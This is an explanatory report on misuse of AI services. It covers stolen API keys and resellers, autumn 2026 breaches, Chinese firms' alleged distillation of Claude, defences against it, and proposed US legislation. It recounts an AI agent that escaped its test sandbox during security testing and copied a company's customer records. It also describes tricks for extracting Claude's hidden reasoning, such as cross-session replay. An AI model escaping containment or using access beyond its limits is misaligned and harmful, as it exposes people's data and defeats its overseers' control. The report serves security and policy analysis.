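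On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people as developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

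Microsoft called the effect on the group a powerful deterrent. The members' reaction shows that the seizure frightened them, but not that it deterred other criminals. According to Microsoft's own complaint, the group stopped using the stolen keys in September 2024 because the company had cancelled and replaced them, a simpler measure than the seizure. Microsoft also predicted that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more keys.

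The lawsuit helped Microsoft identify the defendants, which cancelling keys could not do, but it has not stopped the wider trade. Identification matters for people who live where police will act on the information.

### The breaches of autumn 2026

Thieves can collect keys faster by stealing from a company that stores them for many customers. Northflank, which hosts other businesses' software, told its customers on 30 October 2026 to replace every password and key they had stored there. It said some customers had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

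Northflank made its first repair 19 minutes after a security alert, but the repair could not protect keys the attackers had already copied. Each customer therefore had to cancel its own keys with each AI provider and check its bills for use it didn't recognise. Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected.

That same month, Fireworks AI lost digital keys in the first of the two breaches that Greig reported. In the second, intruders took the company's data and used its computing power.

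Press reports initially placed a third company, WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies' software, in the same wave. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) linked the disclosures to hackers who were harvesting AI keys and using AI tools to speed up their attacks. Two days later, WorkOS gave a different explanation for its own breach.

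According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an AI agent escaped from its isolated test environment while a security researcher was testing its hacking ability. The agent found an internal sales tool that WorkOS had left open to the internet, got in with an easily guessed credential and copied customer records in bulk. The researcher came forward, and an outside forensics firm matched the evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher said the data had been deleted and never shared.

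WorkOS's records of the break-in and the mass download that followed looked much as they would have if a criminal had been responsible. The company learned otherwise only because the researcher contacted it. Timing and technique are therefore weak evidence that a breach was part of a criminal campaign, particularly now that AI agents can carry out break-ins that nobody intended.

### Novelty, price and filters

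The forum members wanted to try a model that almost nobody else could use. According to their own source, they did little with it, and doing more would have increased the risk of losing access. Anthropic would not have sold them access at any price.

A reseller's typical customer can buy the same model legally but wants it for less or without the maker's rules. Microsoft's complaint includes both kinds. Microsoft accuses four unnamed users of making abusive images of celebrities, while three others apparently made nothing that broke its content rules and probably just wanted the service without paying the full price.

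None of these people needed the weights. To run a stolen frontier model, they would have had to find and pay for powerful computers, while a stolen login gave them access to a model that was already running. Someone who only wants an unfiltered image generator can also download a free one, though it may be weaker and they have to run it themselves.

People who use a model without permission still depend on the provider's computers, so the provider can read their requests, notice unusual patterns and cut off the account. This is why the forum members kept to harmless websites and why resellers keep changing keys. Someone making pictures or writing software may accept these risks. An attacker who needs to hide his requests from the model's maker, or to keep using the model for years, has a much stronger reason to steal the weights.

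## Copying a model through its answers: distillation by Chinese AI companies

Anthropic and three American security agencies accuse several Chinese companies of querying American models millions of times through networks of false accounts and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic has described in detail how the companies collected answers from its Claude models, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Much less is known about how much the answers improved the Chinese models, or about what the Chinese government knew.

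### How one model learns from another

Distillation starts with a set of prompts that cover the skills the copier wants, such as fixing software or solving math problems. The copier sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and keeps the good answers. For a coding task, it can run each program and keep only those that work.

The copier then trains its own model, the student, to make the saved answers more probable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

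$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer, *y<sub><t</sub>* is the part of the answer before it, and *T* is the length of the answer in tokens. *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the student, with weights *θ*, assigns to the teacher's next token. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if that probability is 10%, but only 0.1 if it is 90%. After training on many answers, the student writes much like the teacher.

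The teacher's reasoning is often more useful to the student than its final answer. Many models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and a record of those steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, gives the student a method to imitate. AI companies therefore try to hide the traces from customers. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

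A copier can also use the stronger model as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, and the teacher only has to write a score or a short comment.

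### What the copy gains

The student learns to handle the kinds of problems in the training set as the teacher does, and some of that ability carries over to other problems. It does not get the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods. The student also needs to be a capable model already. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its accuracy.

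Reasoning traces have produced better results. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Fewer than a million good examples can therefore greatly improve a student model that is well behind its teacher. R1 still did better than the student, and a company that wants to overtake the teacher needs more than the teacher's answers.

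Anthropic's main security concern is that the student gains abilities without the teacher's safeguards. The company's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reports experiments showing that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. Claude's refusals do not reliably carry over, because a copier can leave them out of the training data, though it can also add safeguards of its own.

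### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
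|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure; the timing matched its public product plans |

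MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1%, but its requests were well suited to training. In some of them, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This gets around the rule that hides Claude's real reasoning, but an explanation written to fit a known answer may be a poorer training example than the reasoning that originally produced the answer.

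The evidence against MiniMax is the most informative because Anthropic watched the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly, but the volume of requests and the narrow range of tasks make the switch look like an attempt to collect the best available training data.

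Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. It has not published the records behind the attributions. Its competitors have made similar accusations based on their own records. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. These companies stand to gain if the US government acts against Chinese competitors, but their similar accounts make it less likely that Anthropic misread its logs.

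### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were or which models were used, so any estimate of the cost depends on assumptions. When it published its findings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the more capable Opus 4.5 was listed at $5 and $25.

| Assumed average exchange | Cost at Sonnet prices | Cost at Opus prices |
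|---|---|---|
| Short problem: 1,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $530,000 | $880,000 |
| Coding task: 20,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $1.4 million | $2.4 million |

The coding figures probably fit better, because most of the exchanges were MiniMax's and concerned coding. Requests late in a long coding session can be several times larger, though Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost between $5,000 and $23,000.

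These sums are much smaller than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. They leave out the computing needed to train the student model and the staff who design the prompts and check the answers. They may also overstate what the companies paid, since resellers often charge less than the list price.

### Transfer stations

The companies reached Claude mostly through proxy resellers, known in China as "transfer stations". These resellers use stolen keys and open their own accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. They spread their clients' requests across many accounts and replace any accounts that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' ordinary ones.

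Spreading the work across many accounts makes each one look ordinary. In the February campaigns, each account averaged about 690 exchanges, which a busy developer could easily exceed. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst is also harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts and noticing near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and requests that arrived in coordinated bursts.

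Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude, often without the customers' knowledge, and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for image recognition, bought these kinds of transcripts and used them for distillation. A company can buy transcripts without having an account, so banning its accounts can't stop it.

MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect conversations. This inference is reasonable because a Chinese AI company has little other reason to promote its American competitors while hiding its own name, though MiniMax could also be reselling to make money.

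Shared resellers also make attribution harder. Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the electronics company. The account alone therefore doesn't show which company is behind a request, so investigators have to rely on the request's content and the data attached to it.

### The campaigns of spring and summer 2026

The copying continued after the February disclosure. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in just over six weeks. By September, Anthropic had attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published counts for five of them.

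| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, called Z.ai outside China | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

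At the rates assumed earlier, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost between $5 million and $23 million. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its requests to have Claude clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and other companies used Claude to grade answers or write code for their own research.

Several companies found ways to extract the hidden reasoning. Alibaba's requests each included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning in the answer. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

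Moonshot and DeepSeek used a method that Anthropic calls a cross-session replay attack. When Claude reasons, the customer's program receives a code representing its reasoning and sends the code back with the next message so Claude can continue. Moonshot saved the code, started a new conversation and got Claude to turn the code back into readable text.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. It gave customers better answers than its own model might have produced, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek picked out people using certain coding tools and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus.

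Xiaomi is accused of a variation on this, in which it saved developers' sessions with its own model and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the model free, and then extended the offer, to collect more sessions.

Forwarding requests also exposed the customers' secrets to an American company. According to Anthropic, one of Moonshot's users was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and had loaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek passed on working passwords for a Russian government database. A company acting on Chinese government orders would have had strong reasons to keep such material away from Anthropic, so these cases suggest that the companies were pursuing commercial goals. Officials might still have known about the distillation without knowing what it exposed.

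### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the agencies' joint cybersecurity advisory as the US government's most detailed public account of the practice.

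The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They gave no evidence alongside the claim, though they may hold secret intelligence. On American intelligence analysts' standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Awareness is a much weaker accusation than direction or support. The allegations have been in the news since at least February, so the Chinese government could have learned of them that way.

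Some of the public details can't be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they listed include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed.

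DeepSeek published updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. Data from Sonnet 4.5 could have gone into a version of V3 released that December, but that would mean the campaign continued past mid-2025. The list also contains "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never sold under those names. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

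The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A company can train on that model's answers without using false accounts or breaking any rule against copying. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. According to Anthropic's September report, published two days later, Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus models, and the report names only Zhipu as having tried to distill Fable. Anthropic's report is compatible with the agencies' claim but doesn't confirm it.

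These mistakes suggest careless editing more than a false accusation, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported similar activity from their own records. But they make the agencies' other claims harder to accept on trust. Part of the advisory may rest on what the American companies told the government, in which case that part does not independently confirm the companies' reports. However, the agencies also describe how the Chinese companies tested answers for signs of tampering, which an American provider would have had trouble seeing in its own logs.

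The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how good their models would have been without them. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

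### Defences

The agencies advised American AI companies to do three things:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually heavy use
- subtly change the answers sent to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training
- share information with other AI companies, cloud providers and resellers of access, so that they can recognise a campaign spread across several of them

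The second of these carries the most risk for honest customers, because a customer wrongly suspected of copying gets worse answers without knowing it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on an AI discussion forum, complains that Anthropic's filters have often blocked legitimate work. It contrasts secret measures with Anthropic's approach to suspected distillation, which is to switch the user to an Opus model and tell them so. An innocent customer who is told can complain, but a copier who is told learns that it has been caught. Copiers who test the quality of answers may notice secret changes anyway.

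Anthropic has concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning. It shows customers a summary and encrypts the original. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check of the same name that the company has added. When a customer's program sends encrypted reasoning back, the system verifies that the instructions, tools and messages before it have not changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the reasoning removed. This blocks a common trick, in which a copier edits the earlier conversation so that Claude prints its hidden reasoning.

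The check can also break legitimate programs, such as those that shorten a long conversation to save money, so Anthropic began with accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. Older accounts are still exempt for several models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which may make those accounts more valuable to resellers. The check applies to all accounts on the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, so a copier can't move the reasoning it has collected to a new account after a ban.

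On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data copiers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic called this early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

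This is a large improvement if it lasts, but Anthropic can measure only the copying it detects. The figure also concerns Claude's reasoning, and copiers can still save its final answers. Even a 90% cut in a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic counted for all three companies in February. Anthropic's own experiments found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than the copiers had collected.

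Copiers can also move to whichever model is easiest to copy. Zhipu gave up trying to obtain Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to be less well protected. One company's defences may therefore lead copiers to target its competitors, which is a good reason to follow the agencies' advice to share information.

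### The argument over legitimacy

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

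The companies have said little. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic's June letter. The article relied instead on Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime as a buyer of Claude transcripts. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier accusation by telling reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its training data from the web probably included text written by AI.

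Distillation is a normal technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic calls it legitimate. It complains that the Chinese companies lacked permission and used false accounts to get around its ban. In its reply, the ministry defends the technique but does not answer the allegation about the accounts.

The law gives a model's answers little protection. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that copyright does not cover material generated entirely by AI, because no human wrote it. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, and answers that a company sends to its customers are hard to call secret. Anthropic has a better trade secret argument for Claude's encrypted reasoning, which it tries to keep from everyone. It could also sue for breach of its terms of service, which forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.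 But a company that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted those terms. Members of Congress have proposed new laws against this kind of copying.

American AI companies also built their models on other people's work, often without asking. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's accusations with its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the settlement concerned how Anthropic got the books. Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese companies similarly concerns how they got its models' answers. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that the company's web crawler now avoids password-protected pages and obeys sites that ask not to be copied. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it doesn't make using false accounts and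 stolen cards legitimate.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It also supports export controls on AI chips, and says that observers wrongly treat this progress as proof that the controls have failed. If distillation explains much of the progress, the progress is weaker evidence against the controls. Anthropic therefore has both a political and a commercial reason to emphasise distillation.

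The Chinese companies evidently valued Claude's answers, since they tested thousands of tricks, risked their customers' trust and kept going after Anthropic had exposed them. But those answers can't explain all of the companies' progress. DeepSeek has published original methods for training models with less computing, which it would not have found by saving answers to coding problems. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are also fewer than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train small models from R1, although it may have collected more from other providers.

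Research has not settled how much stolen reasoning traces help a company train its own model. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, notes that studies conflict on whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves reasoning more. Many companies now use both, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from the teacher model.

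Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's October measures will partly test this. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, they probably depended heavily on answers from American models. If they keep pace, either the answers mattered less than Anthropic believes or the companies are getting them from someone else.

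## Proposed United States laws against model copying

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several measures against foreign companies that train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. One bill would publicly name the companies that do this and could lead to sanctions. Two others would help American AI companies defend themselves, through official guidance and an exemption from competition law. None of the three appears to have become law by early December. The government already had the power to restrict exports to the accused Chinese companies, but by October it had not used that power in response to distillation.

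### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 in April. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), targets "model extraction attacks" on closed-source models with American owners. An attack is the unauthorised extraction of a model's abilities to build or improve another model, by queries that do any of the following:

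- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use false or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid using the answers to train another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their number and pattern, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic published this kind of evidence against MiniMax. Officials would not have to find traces of the copied answers in the finished model, which would be very difficult.

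The bill also covers foreign resellers that knowingly give Chinese companies access to models whose terms exclude users in China. It exempts services that only help people in such countries reach the internet for free expression.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify the copiers and resellers, and any government agencies that had given them material help. It would publish the copiers' names for up to five years. The penalties don't depend on a link to a government, so officials would avoid the problem that undid Linwei Ding's espionage convictions. The bill sets no standard of proof, and it forbids officials to publish AI companies' confidential information without permission. An accused company could therefore be listed without seeing the records used against it.

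The President could then freeze a copier's American assets under emergency economic powers, and a committee of officials from several departments would have to vote on adding copiers to the Entity List. Read literally, the bill requires a vote only on companies that officials identify after the first assessment. The vote is due 210 days after the bill becomes law, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have only 30 days of new findings to consider. The first assessment would cover the 2026 campaigns, so the committee would not have to vote on the companies behind them, though the President could still freeze their assets.

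The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the work would need the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. It also estimates that the bill would affect "very few additional people and entities".

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that distillation lets China get around the export controls on AI chips, because a company can copy an American model instead of training its own. This is partly right, since copying saves research and some computing, but the copier still needs chips to train the student model and run it for customers.

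The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, according to *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to a larger bill through *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which puts the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. It is unclear whether the House accepted the amendment, but Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

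### What an Entity List designation would do

Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and officials often refuse one. But a company can copy a model through an API without receiving any of these exports. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, but some reach Claude through false accounts, and a listing would not make those accounts easier to detect.

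The listing would instead hurt other parts of the copier's business. An AI company buys chips, servers, networking equipment and software, much of it American, and its suppliers would have to stop selling or obtain licences. The added pressure would be limited because the best American AI chips already need a licence for China. A company can also rent computing in another country without importing anything. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, therefore urges the Commerce Department to consider copiers' remote access to American chips.

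Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation. Anthropic caught it copying Claude in the summer of 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee says that NIST, the US standards agency, found a Zhipu model to be better at hacking than any other model with freely downloadable weights. The listing evidently did not stop Zhipu from copying Claude or improving its own models, though the company might have progressed further with easier access to American technology.

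In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the administration had listed none over distillation by mid-October. Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later, and there has been no public sign of one since.

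The committee that manages the list can already add a foreign company by majority vote if specific facts suggest that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, so a lack of legal power does not explain the delay. Diplomacy is a more likely reason. In a trade truce agreed on 30 October 2025, China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports and the United States suspended a rule extending the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries. New listings of well-known AI companies could have put that truce at risk.

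Officials may also want to keep the penalty in reserve. Just Security published a proposal to escalate in phases, using the Entity List alongside financial sanctions to change the companies' behaviour.

IAPS also suggests considering the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the State Department used in October against Ding's company and an investor. That law applies only to trade secret theft, so it would fit extracting Claude's hidden reasoning better than copying its ordinary answers.

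### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, two House committees, one on homeland security and the other on competition with China, published the results of a seven-month investigation, mainly into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five groups of recommendations: build American alternatives, track which models companies are using, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. These proposals to Congress and the government are not binding.

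Those costs are hard to impose through American customers. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. An Entity List designation would not change this, because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it.

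The committees found that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model combines all three. The recommendation to build American alternatives may therefore do more to reduce the benefits of copying.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST

Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides announced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would not impose penalties. It would also have NIST bring together government and industry experts to write standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

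Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind the United States and copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost until it can overtake an exhausted American industry. Those figures are his own. Distillation alone would not produce the original research needed to overtake the United States, but the argument explains why a government might tolerate its companies' copying without ordering it.

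The guidance would probably help smaller AI companies most, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have specialists working on the problem. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing of models and data. H.R. 8283 has its own definition and would also require the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to publish best practices. If Congress passed both bills, companies might have to work with two definitions.

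### Sharing information between competitors

A copier can spread its requests across several American companies, so each sees only part of the campaign. The think tank CNAS has suggested that these companies share details of suspicious accounts, the networks those accounts use, patterns of behaviour and hashes of prompts, which are short codes computed from the text. Two companies can compare hashes to learn whether they received the same prompt without revealing it, though a copier can defeat an exact comparison by changing a word.

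Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange some security information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports his testimony and adds that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all smaller AI companies are outside the forum.

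US antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to restrict supply. Felstead (2025) identifies market allocation, output restrictions and information exchange as the main antitrust risks when AI companies cooperate on safety. If one company tells the others that it has banned a customer for distillation, and they ban that customer too, this may look like an illegal boycott. A business wrongly accused of distillation by one company could lose access to every leading model at once. The companies could also learn who their competitors' customers are and how much they buy.

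In July 2026 senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to reduce the legal risk. The bill would let companies share information about listed AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's release or use, as long as they first notified the Justice Department in writing. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. In June Bob Latta, a sponsor of the House version, had proposed an earlier text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

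The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) states that boycotts and price-fixing would stay illegal. The bill's text protects customers less than this suggests, because its express rule against boycotts covers sharing information but not agreements to limit a model's use. Competitors might therefore try to defend a joint refusal to serve certain customers as a security measure. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop them, but the bill keeps the competitors' notices secret from the public, so the customers might never learn about the agreement.

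The bill may also cover less distillation than its sponsors intend. It covers copying by a foreign adversary's government or by a company that such a government owns, controls or directs. In their September advisory, the American agencies accused the Chinese companies only of acting with their government's likely awareness. A company that wanted to share evidence about MiniMax might have to rely on another part of the bill, which covers unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of, for example, helping someone develop a cyberweapon.

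Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle to cooperation. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also discourage it. Members of an institute that advised on the bill and supports it wrote the article. Meserole's testimony is still good evidence that company lawyers are restricting these discussions.

A quicker remedy would be a statement from the antitrust agencies. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Such a statement does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and in 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

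### Copiers in Europe and the United States

The proposals would treat the same conduct differently depending on the copier's nationality.

| Proposal | Chinese copier | European copier | American copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Public list, possible sanctions | The same, if it copies an American-owned closed model | No penalty |
| NIST guidance | Main target of the voluntary standards | Not a target unless it acts for a company in one of the four countries or NIST's director names it | Not a target |
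| Antitrust exemption | Covers sharing if its government owns, controls or directs it, or if the copying creates another listed risk | Covers sharing only if the copying creates another listed risk | The same as for a European copier |
| House committees' report | Main target | Not a target | Not a target |

H.R. 8283 covers people and companies in Europe because it counts any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern". A French company that broke Anthropic's terms to train its own model would qualify. The bill would let officials sanction that company, though they would probably hesitate to do so over a breach of contract because France is an ally.

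An American start-up could use the same false accounts to copy the same model without appearing on the list. A practical reason for the difference is that Anthropic can sue an American competitor and collect damages. But such a suit would have to rely on contract, fraud or computer-crime law, because none of these proposals makes distillation itself illegal. H.R. 8283 also protects only American-owned models, so it would not apply to an American company that copied a French model.

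The NIST standards would be more even-handed in practice. A method that detects coordinated accounts works wherever their owner lives.

### Research, retaliation and competition

Critics of H.R. 8283 worry that it could discourage ordinary research. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation is "not inherently nefarious", and CNAS (2026) gives the example of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3.

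The bill exempts training that the model's owner permits, so most of this work is safe. The danger is that the bill relies on terms of service, which private companies write and can change at any time. A British university that trained a small safety filter on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could meet the bill's definition of an attacker. Critics want that definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and want the bill to explicitly protect open-source and safety research, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

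That change would have little downside, because most of the campaigns that Anthropic described involved false accounts. It still wouldn't cover companies such as SenseTime, which allegedly bought other people's conversations with Claude. The current definition may not cover them either, since it concerns querying a model and a buyer of transcripts doesn't have to query one.

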